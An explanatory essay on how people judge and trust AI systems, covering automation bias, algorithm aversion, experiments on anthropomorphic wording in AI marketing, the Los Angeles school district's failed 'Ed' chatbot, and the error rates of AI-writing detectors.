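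The length of an explanation is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, because a language model can write a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

The researchers also had the models say that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of an answer. Participants were much less confident in an answer when the text expressed doubt. Both gaps became smaller when the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own probability. People will therefore take a warning seriously if the product gives it at the right time.

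A warning did not help participants find the right answer, though. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82 percent of the time. When they disagreed, they were right in 33 percent of cases and the model was right in 39 percent. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mostly helps people who can then ask a better source.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why the models' ordinary explanations sound more certain than the probabilities the models assign to their answers justify. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely next words may be ones that support it. Neither reason involves advertising, so a chatbot could sound too certain even if the company selling it described it modestly.

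Human-like presentation may add to this trust. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested different designs of an AI financial adviser on 1,256 people. Among participants who knew little about finance, those who found the adviser more human-like trusted its competence more and, through that trust, saw less risk in its advice. Among participants who knew a lot, those who found it more human-like saw more risk. The analysis compared participants by how human-like they found the adviser, not just by which design they saw, so some may have found it human-like because they already trusted it.

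### Past success

The best reason to trust an adviser is that its earlier advice was good. But users can usually check a chatbot only on questions they already know something about. If it does well on those, they may rely on it for questions they couldn't answer themselves. This is riskier with a chatbot than with a person, because a language model's abilities are more uneven.

Little direct evidence shows that early success misleads chatbot users in this way, but an experiment with radiologists comes close. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut the share of mammograms that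 inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

The participants were trained and looked at the evidence themselves, yet many rated it wrongly when the suggestion was wrong. But they all saw the ten correct suggestions first, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect came from that early success.

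### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over other evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The classic experiment is in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone.

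Half of the students received prompts from an automated aid on when to respond and what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Over the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response and a wrong prompt for another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41 percent) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18 (3 percent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65 percent) of the six wrong prompts, even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them.

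Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists several explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered for why people follow computers. People avoid mental effort where they can, they work less hard when they share a task, and they tend to obey authority figures, including computers they think are smarter than they are. Only the explanation about authority requires people to regard the computer as an expert, since a person may also follow a prompt because checking it is a nuisance.

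On average, the students estimated that the aid was right about 81 or 82 percent of the time, but it was right about 94 percent of the time. They underrated the aid and still followed it when it was wrong, which is a good reason not to infer what people believe about a system from how much they rely on it.

Students with the aid also responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 for students without it. But this count treats every event as equally important, and handling five more radio calls doesn't make up for missing an engine fire.

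Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, but later said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Chatbot users who say in surveys that they check the answers may likewise check less than they claim.

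None of these systems wrote fluent prose. Fluent, assured language seems likely to make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. There is better evidence that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports. The review also reports that adding an explanation doesn't reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more.

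But doctors don't always copy what a program gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, which found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who had not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence that the doctors would have caught a mistake, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have concluded anyway.

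### When people reject an algorithm

People can also abandon a system that performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked participants to play a business school's admissions officer and predict how well real students had done. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes from the same data. Before the paid round, some participants saw how 15 of the model's predictions compared with the true results. Others saw this for their own predictions, for both, or for neither. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

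Participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. The model did better than the human forecasters in all five studies, so rejecting it tended to cost people money. Dietvorst and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, and think people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route thinks little of it, but may stop using a GPS that picks one.

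*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) mentions two possible reasons. People may start out expecting too much accuracy from an algorithm, and they may doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. If excessive expectations are the cause, a seller who promises near-perfection is creating problems for later, as Digital Equipment Corporation found when its staff expected an "expert" program to be good from the start.

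Logg and colleagues point out that this research shows something narrower than many people claim when they cite it as proof that the public distrusts algorithms. In the groups that had seen no predictions, participants chose the model more often than the human. Together the two papers suggest that people are willing to trust an algorithm at first and become less willing once they see it make mistakes.

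People who never see a system's mistakes have no reason to lose their initial trust in it. Participants in the admissions study learned the true result after every prediction, but chatbot users rarely find out whether an answer was right. A made-up court case looks like a real one until somebody searches for it, and a person who follows mediocre tax advice may never discover how much better advice would have saved.

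People also judge AI against the human alternative. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI to a human only if they think it is more capable and that the task doesn't need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer the human. According to MIT Sloan, people favour AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales, but resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis, where they want someone to recognise what is particular about them. The belief that machines are impersonal can therefore make people more or less willing to use AI, depending on the task. The researchers had coders rate how capable AI would seem in each situation, so the ratings may not match what the participants thought.

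A second review, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 results from about 76,000 people. On average, people were slightly averse to AI, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent ones.

Shekar's participants didn't know the source of the AI answers they rated so highly, so their ratings are consistent with people's resistance to AI in medicine. When the researchers added labels in another experiment, people found GPT-3's accurate answers more trustworthy if they were labeled as a doctor's than if they were labeled as AI. Someone can prefer a doctor and still find a chatbot's written answer more convincing. The chatbot's answer may also be the only one available at home in the evening.

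### Whether knowing less makes people more receptive

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies that seem to support the idea that people who know least about AI trust it most. In the paper, *AI literacy* means what people know about AI, as measured by a test, and *receptivity* means willingness to use it.

In one of the studies, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Students who got ten more questions right averaged about half a point lower. The result held when the researchers excluded the more than 40 percent of students who failed an attention check. Yet when the researchers asked 36 executives at a large insurance company which customers they would target with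 AI products, all 36 chose the ones who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, especially when it does something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. For tasks that don't seem to require those qualities, people who knew more about AI were more receptive to it than people who knew less. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) adds that selling AI as magic may encourage customers to overestimate it.

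In Tully's data, people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that ignorance leads people to treat AI as an expert, although people often cite it as evidence for that.

The finding is also weaker for chatbots than for other products. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed the study that asked 401 people which AI tools they had used. People who knew less were clearly more likely to have tried image generators, health apps and other less common tools. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, the link was statistically significant with one set of controls but not with another.

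By contrast, *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) concludes that beginners tend to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge judge it best, and very heavy users may rely on it too much. This doesn't strictly contradict Tully, because familiarity is not the same as a test score. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) calls the evidence on literacy nuanced, and finds that people with less education are less enthusiastic about AI. The typical person who trusts AI too much could therefore just as well be a professional who uses it all day and has stopped checking its answers as someone who has never learned how it works.

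### How people underrate AI

Surveys show a large difference between AI experts and the public, mostly in how much good they expect from AI. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts about the next 20 years. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17 percent of the public. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 and 23 percent.

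The questions were about AI's consequences, so the answers don't show that the public underrates its ability. Someone may expect AI to be bad for jobs because they think it can do the work. The experts' careers in the field also give them a reason to be optimistic, as well as knowledge. To show that people underrate a system's ability, we need to compare how they use its advice with how good the advice is.

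In Logg's experiment, described earlier, participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45. For advice from one random person, a weight of about 0.5 is usually best, because averaging two guesses cancels some of the error. The algorithm's advice combined 415 guesses, so it deserved far more weight than that, and it was within a pound of the truth, so even the people who "appreciated" the algorithm used it too little.

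Logg and colleagues gave similar tasks to national security professionals who make forecasts for a living. These experts relied on the algorithm even less than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate. Expertise can lead people to dismiss a good answer, although it often helps them spot a bad one, as it did for the most experienced radiologists.

The same thing may have happened in the 2024 trial in which doctors' diagnoses hardly improved with access to GPT-4. The doctors did not save much time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they spent an average of 519 seconds on each case, compared with 565 for doctors without GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance.

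As models improve, people who once overestimated them can also come to underestimate them. If the user who expected 80 right answers out of 100 switches to a model that gets 95 right and still expects 80, she underestimates it by 15 points. Steyvers and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, so their participants' confidence might be too low for some of today's systems on the same questions.

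A user who knows how often a system is right may still not know which answers are wrong. If she correctly expects 80 of 100 answers to be right but can't tell which 20 are wrong, she must either check all 100 or accept some of the errors.

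## Whether wording changes what readers believe

The case against AI marketing begins with the claim that readers think a program is more capable, or more like a person, when a company describes it as thinking or understanding. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) state the general idea strongly in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, writing that terminology "fundamentally shapes our conceptualization of abstract phenomena". They credit this to philosophers of language rather than to an experiment with readers.

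Ibrahim and Cheng measured how common human-like wording has become among researchers. They took the summaries of more than 200,000 computer science papers and had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in sentences about a system. By this test, 34 percent of the summaries contained at least one human-like sentence in January 2023, and 40 percent did in December 2024. For papers on language models, the share reached 48 percent.

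Even if a wording is common, it may not change what readers believe. To find out whether it does, researchers have to randomly assign readers to different wordings.

### The same articles in two wordings

In an experiment for *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) took three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products, and edited each into two versions. The human-like version used verbs that people normally use for minds and made the system the one acting. The plain version used more neutral verbs or made the system a tool that people use. For example, the human-like version of a magazine article says nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version says nobody fully understands "the mechanisms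 behind them".

One of the articles was OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, an early version of models that the company said spend more time thinking. Some participants therefore read real company marketing, edited to contain more or fewer mental verbs.

The participants were Americans who had no computing degree and had never taken a course on AI. They answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the versions. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people. Of these, 97 had read warnings of catastrophe instead of the edited articles.

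The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will match or replace human workers, how far testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. The effect of the wording is the change in one group's answers minus the change in the other's. For example, readers of the human-like articles about language models and readers of the plain versions both became 0.13 points more positive about AI's effect on society, on a five-point scale, so the estimated effect of the wording was zero.

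Hou and colleagues judged these differences with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the answers were five times as probable if the wording made no difference as if it made some. The researchers treated factors below 3 as inconclusive.

For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. It was inconclusive on whether AI will be at least as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. The table gives some of the factors in favour of no effect. A number below 1 leans towards an effect.

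| Outcome | Both combined | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| AI will replace human experts | 4.9 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| AI will match doctors | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI will match teachers | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 |

For language models alone, seven outcomes favoured no effect and the rest were inconclusive. Only the question about teachers leaned towards an effect. The share of people who expected AI to match teachers rose from 30 to 34 percent among readers of the human-like articles, but did not rise among readers of the plain ones. This is weak evidence, because if the 13 outcomes were unrelated, at least one difference that large would appear about half the time even if wording had no effect.

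### What the warnings changed

The group that read warnings was included to check that the experiment could detect an effect, since otherwise finding none would mean little. Its articles, which the researchers did not rewrite, included a paper on catastrophic risks from AI and a newspaper report on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. After reading them, the group rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower, with a Bayes factor of more than 147,000 in favour of a change. Its confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 37). The safety questions differed before and after the reading, but this can't explain the fall, because scores rose in all four other groups.

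Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may be more sensitive to the information in a text than to its style. This fits the experiment by Logg and colleagues in which people gave the same number more weight when they read that an algorithm had produced it. People learned from that label where the number came from, whereas readers may learn nothing new when "processes" replaces "thinks".

The experiment is more informative about general attitudes to AI than about belief in its expertise. The warnings did not clearly change whether people expected AI to match doctors or teachers, so we don't know whether one reading session can shift those views. Those questions are also about the distant future, and someone could doubt that AI will ever replace teachers but still accept a chatbot's answers without question today.

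The researchers also kept the articles' content the same, including the claims about ability. Both versions of OpenAI's announcement compared the model's performance on hard tests with that of PhD students, and one comprehension question was about this comparison. If the comparison made readers think of the model as an expert, it did so in both groups, so the experiment could not detect the effect.

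Smaller effects are also possible. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers thought plausible, and for five-point scales Hou and colleagues allowed for effects of around half a point, which is larger than the warnings' effect. When they halved this figure as a check, only two of the 13 outcomes for language models still passed the threshold for favouring no effect, although none passed the one for favouring an effect. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that human-like wording about language models could still have moved opinions of AI's effect on society by about 0.15 points either way, slightly more than the articles themselves did.

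### Choosing between products

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, used product descriptions of under 80 words. This is closer to the length of a sales pitch, and few people read eight pages before they try a product. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two systems for legal recommendations and two for online health diagnosis. For each product, they wrote one description with human-like wording, using the four categories described earlier, and one without.

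Each of the 954 participants saw every pair of products, with one described in human-like terms and the other plainly. Some said which product they would trust more for themselves, some said which they thought would give its users better output, and some answered both questions. On the first question, participants picked the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 percent. They also picked it 51 percent of the time on the second question, and chance could explain either result.

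Human-like wording did seem to help some products. In the first of the two studies, 74 percent of participants trusted a hobby recommender more than an investment recommender when the hobby recommender had a human-like description, compared with 58 percent when it had a plain one. Human-like wording also helped both personal assistants.

The preference for human-like descriptions of recommenders and assistants seems to depend more on the kind of product than on the kind of verb. The researchers first described these products with words such as "know" and "decide". In the second study, they used those words for tutoring and shopping apps, and described the recommenders and assistants as acting independently. The preference did not move to the tutoring and shopping apps. People still preferred the human-like descriptions of personal assistants, and they leaned the same way on recommenders,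 though not by enough to rule out chance. Some of these exceptions may be flukes, because the researchers made many comparisons. The same is true of the finding that only people between 61 and 65 strongly preferred the human-like descriptions.

Participants' comments suggest they were mostly thinking about the task. Some chose the product that would do less harm if it failed, and others thought computers were better with numbers than with text. A few did not understand the plain descriptions, even though these were more accurate.

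The forced choice limits what the study can show, because people who distrusted both products still had to pick one. The study would also have missed any readers who thought the product with the human-like description was cleverer but didn't trust it more.

### "Trustworthy" or "reliable"

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested the effect of calling AI "trustworthy" rather than "reliable". Deroy is the philosopher who objects to "trustworthy AI" in official guidelines. Each of the 478 participants read a short definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then three stories about AI that helps with planning a route, parking or steering. The stories were identical except for the label and words derived from it.

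The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the AI or how confident they would feel driving with it. They also gave similar answers on whether such systems are "competent in their area of expertise", which is close to the belief critics of marketing worry about.

Two of the eight questions on accepting the technology were exceptions. People who read "trustworthy" expected the system to be easier to learn, though this result only just reached statistical significance. They were also more likely to agree that automotive AI cares about our well-being. The second effect is clearer, but Dorsch and Deroy point out that their own definition may have caused it, because participants had just read in it that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms".

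Bender co-wrote the product study, so both it and the car study come from teams that include prominent critics of human-like language. If the researchers' views had influenced the results, we would expect the studies to find harm. Together with the experiment by Hou and colleagues, these studies are good evidence that human-like words alone don't have a large, immediate effect, but they don't show that every kind of marketing claim is harmless.

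### Descriptions and designs

Inie and colleagues distinguish human-like description, which is what a company, journalist or politician writes about a system, from human-like design, which is what the company builds into it, such as a name, a face, a voice or a habit of writing "I". Everyone who uses a product encounters its design, even if they never read an advertisement for it. An experiment on a friendly chatbot tests design, so it can't show that the word "thinks" in a headline misleads people. Description and design also need different remedies, because a company can correct a misleading description without changing the product.

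*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested how a chatbot's design affects what people think of it. In six countries, 2,400 people each talked with a chatbot in their own language. The most human-like version had a name such as Alex, wrote informally, varied its response speed, and asked friendly questions. The least human-like version had a robot icon and kept to the facts. People rated the first version about 0.4 points more human-like on a five-point scale, but not significantly more intelligent or competent.

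According to the paper's abstract, human-likeness increased in every country. The detailed results show a significant increase in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. Human-like design also did not raise trust everywhere, and the researchers warn that a feature that builds trust in one country may reduce it in another.

In an earlier study, the same researchers asked 1,100 people in ten countries what made a chatbot seem human or not. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. Yet when asked directly in a questionnaire, 75 percent of the same people rated the chatbot towards the "conscious" end of the scale. Asking about a belief directly can therefore make it seem to matter more to people than it does.

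Reani and colleagues separately varied the picture, name and writing style of an AI financial adviser. A human-like style raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale, and a photograph of a person raised them by about 0.20. Calling the adviser "David" instead of giving it a bot number made almost no difference to these ratings. None of these features significantly changed how much people trusted the adviser.

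A product can also suggest competence by displaying what it can do. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed 270 Reddit users a discussion about vaccines next to an AI assistant. The assistant only summarised the post for some users, while for others it also tagged the topic and checked facts. Some versions included a short explanation of the output.

People who saw three functions noticed that the assistant could do more, but rated it only slightly higher on intelligence and on having the ability and expertise the task needed. Both differences could be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The explanations did not raise either rating significantly. This is some evidence against the worry that people infer general expertise from a few functions, although three small functions are much less impressive than what a leading chatbot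 can do.

Chatbots can also describe their own thinking, and the evidence on how this affects trust is mixed. In *CompanionSim* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less when it attributed reasoning to itself. *Watching AI Think* (2026) collected reactions to a chatbot that displayed expert-style "thoughts" before its replies. Some users called it competent and logical, and one wrote that it "took some time to think through my problem and give a logical answer", which is very close to how OpenAI described o1. But favorable comments can't show how much the display added to users' trust. Other users found the chatbot cold and were less willing to follow its suggestions.

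The clearest sign of harm comes from an experiment that measured behaviour. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. When the answers were wrong, people agreed more with a chatbot that wrote warmly than with a neutral one.

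Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and some never checked. A warm style may therefore lead people to accept errors without making the system seem more expert. But the test had only six quiz questions, and participants earned only ten pence for each one. They might have checked more carefully if they had more to lose from a wrong answer.

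### Claims of expertise, real advertisements and years of exposure

None of these experiments isolates the effect of calling a system an expert. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) comes close. Some participants read that a message about public policy came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and others read that it came from a human policy expert. Labelling the source as AI did not make the messages less persuasive. But both labels contained the word "expert", so comparing them doesn't measure that word's effect. Measuring it would require showing one group the label "expert AI model" and another just "AI model".

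People can also notice a label without being affected by it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), conversations with a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without an added AI label and by 13.1 points with one. Almost everyone who was shown the label remembered it. The researchers could rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did reduce the chatbot's influence. Like the warnings of catastrophe, this gave them information relevant to what they should believe.

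Real advertisements also differ from these tests because they come with a familiar brand, a polished demonstration and often a well-known person making the claim. Participants read carefully because researchers were paying them, while a customer may see only a headline. A company could run a better test on its own website by showing visitors different descriptions of the product at random and measuring how often they accept its wrong answers.

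The effects of repeated exposure are harder to study. About 89 percent of participants in Hou and colleagues' experiment had already used a chatbot, and they had probably been reading about thinking machines for years. A few pages of text, whether plain or human-like, may do little to change the beliefs they had already formed. Hou and colleagues leave open whether small effects build up over time.

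*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites research that followed news coverage over time and found that changes in its tone influence how the public feels about AI. But people can feel positive about AI without thinking it is competent, and a new product can change both the coverage and public opinion. A long experiment would better separate the effect of wording from the effect of new products. Mao and colleagues used a browser extension to alter a Reddit page. A similar tool could replace the mental verbs in everything a group of volunteers reads online about AI for a year. The volunteers would still hear those verbs from friends and on television, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of wording.

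## Decisions in education

In Los Angeles, some of the most extravagant language about a school chatbot came from the school district that bought it, though one might expect slogans to matter less to a district than to the individuals in the experiments on wording. A district that buys software has lawyers, technical staff and months to ask questions, while those individuals read a few pages or chose between short descriptions.

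### Buying a chatbot

On 20 March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, introduced a chatbot called Ed, which appeared on screen as a smiling sun. The district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, presented it as a "personal assistant" for students. *Los Angeles Unified Bets Big on ‘Ed,’ an AI Tool for Students* (Langreo, 2024) reports that Ed could tell families about grades, attendance, coming tests and school buses, and would draw up an individual plan for each student. In its press release, Los Angeles Unified (2024) called Ed an "educational co-pilot" and quoted Carvalho calling it "a game changer". He told the audience at the launch, "We know it will succeed" (The Markup, *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*). In April he told a conference that Ed would speak to students in 100 languages and "fall in love with you".

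The product was more modest. Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* reports that Ed answered only the questions it recognised, and might respond to others with "Ask your teacher". AllHere, a small Boston company, had built it. Chris Whiteley, a former AllHere engineer, shared some of the source code with a reporter, and Keierleber (2024), in *Whistleblower*, quotes the code as giving the chatbot the role of a "friendly, concise customer support agent". That is a fair description of software that looks up a child's grades.

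The district switched off the chatbot on 14 June 2024, less than three months after the launch. It had paid AllHere about $3 million of a five-year contract worth roughly $6 million.

The Los Angeles school district shut down its chatbot, Ed, because the supplier, AllHere, had run out of money. AllHere furloughed most of its employees the same day, and LAist's *Communities demand transparency after Ed, LAUSD’s AI chatbot, fails* reports that the district removed the chatbot because AllHere's staff could no longer supervise it. People often cite Ed as an AI product that didn't work, but a solvent company could have kept the same chatbot running whether or not it helped anyone.

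There is little evidence on whether it did. Carvalho called it "a product that works" in an interview for the Los Angeles Times article *Carvalho, who unplugged school AI chatbot, wants task force*, but the newspaper had trouble finding anyone who had used any part of the system since the launch. The district had tried it on about 1,000 students and said only that the feedback was positive. The district would not tell The Markup how many people had used the chatbot or how well it had performed.

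The best-documented technical fault concerned privacy. Whiteley said that the software attached a student's personal information to every request, even "Hello", and sent seven out of eight requests to servers overseas. He knew of no leak and thought the flaws could be fixed. If he was right, AllHere had handled children's data badly, but Ed's advice could still have been good or bad.

Later investigations have mostly been about money. In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors. They allege that she claimed about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020, when the company had earned about $11,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*). She pleaded not guilty. The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, and he resigned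 in June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him as of Blume (2026), *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*.

Carvalho had also promised that outside experts would find out what went wrong, and expected them to take about three months. Keierleber and Moore (2026), in *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal*, found no published results 19 months later. The district's inspector general had interviewed Whiteley, but the inspector general's annual reports did not mention AllHere.

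The slogans don't explain the purchase well, because the board voted on the contract in mid-2023, the year before the launch speeches. AllHere's reputation may have mattered more. Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe* reports that the company had little experience with AI and was best known for automated messages to families, such as absence notices. A senior official later defended the choice by pointing to favourable press coverage of the company and its founder. The district also planned to share in the profits if other school systems bought the product, which gave it a reason to promote Ed as well as use it.

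Institutional pressure seems the best explanation on current evidence. The Markup describes school leaders who feared missing out, lacked staff and wanted to be at the forefront. California's education department wrote of an "AI revolution". Carvalho was already talking about an individual plan for every student in December 2022, and AI offered a way to deliver it. The federal investigation may still produce a different explanation. Keierleber and Moore obtained an invitation for AllHere and district officials to meet five months before the vote, but could not confirm that the meeting took place.

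San Diego's school board approved a contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin that included an AI tool for suggesting grades on students' writing. The board approved it without discussion, along with more than 70 other items. Its members reportedly didn't know the contract included the tool, so human-like wording can't have misled them about it. A teacher who used the tool said it saved her time but sometimes gave the wrong grade.

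Los Angeles has since become more cautious. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that the board voted in April 2026 to limit screen time in class. It also quotes experts who advise districts to start with a narrow problem and test a product on a small group. The district did run a small test of Ed, but families never saw the results, so they couldn't learn much from it.

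### Judging who wrote an essay

An *AI detector* is a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is, since language models tend to choose more predictable words than people do. Others learn the difference from samples of human and machine writing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which two thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly.

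Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by a machine, with a detector that is right 98 percent of the time on both machine-written and human-written essays. It flags 98 of the machine-written essays, but also 18 (2 percent) of the 900 human-written ones. Of the 116 flags, 98 are correct, or 84 percent.

A detector that is right 53 percent of the time flags 53 machine-written essays and 423 human ones. Only 53 of its 476 flags are correct, or 11 percent. The school would do almost as well by accusing students at random, since 10 percent of all the essays are machine-written. (Both accuracy figures come from an American regulator's case against Workado, a company that sold a detector.)

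In this example, a student flagged by the better detector is 84 percent likely to have cheated, not 98 percent as a teacher might think. The figure depends on how many students cheat. If a machine had written only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag about 20 guilty students and 20 innocent ones.

The score on a single essay is even harder to interpret. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, asks what "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing.

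In practice, detectors rarely have the same error rate on human-written and machine-written essays. Companies usually set them to avoid false accusations, so they miss more machine-written text. Early detectors still wrongly flagged many essays. Schnell recounts a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6 percent, so students could have reduced their risk of being flagged by using AI.

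The leading commercial detectors are now much better. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran one of them, GPTZero, on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged almost none of the essays written before ChatGPT existed, and they found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often.

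In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two AI detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on the abstracts of academic articles. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When a language model wrote new abstracts from the articles, Pangram caught about 97 percent and GPTZero about 85 percent. These results are impressive, but 306 abstracts are too few to rule out a small error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5 percent of texts would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of them. A university that checked 100,000 honest essays with such a detector would falsely flag about 500.

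Both detectors flagged fewer than 4 percent of machine-written abstracts that had been run through a "humanizer", which is software that rewrites text to avoid detection. They flagged between 38 and 80 percent of abstracts that a language model had only reworded, depending on the detector and the period. Karr and colleagues conclude that honest students who use AI for editing run a greater risk than cheats who use a humanizer. However, they had asked the model for better prose that sounded more human, which goes further than correcting grammar. The detectors correctly identified machine-edited wording, but whether such editing is cheating depends on the school's rules.

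Free detectors can be far worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT was released. The share of manuscripts wrongly flagged ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the detector. Professional human editing raised this false-alarm rate from 25 to 32 percent for one detector and lowered it from 17 to 8 percent for another. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. The study measured only false alarms on human writing, so a detector with a rate of zero may flag very little text of any kind.

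A teacher who distrusts detectors and relies on her own judgment instead can do worse. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge a set of essays, about half of which GPTZero had classified as machine-written. When the officers thought an essay was more likely AI than human, their judgment matched GPTZero's 68 percent of the time. By a rough calculation from the published figures, officers with the same skill would suspect about 380 of the 1,000 essays in the earlier example, and about 70 of those would be machine-written.

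The officers' suspicions may have affected real applicants. The programme had banned AI but did not screen essays with a detector. Even so, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission in 2023 and 2024, after the researchers adjusted for hundreds of other characteristics. They could not rule out that some other difference between the applicants explained the gap.

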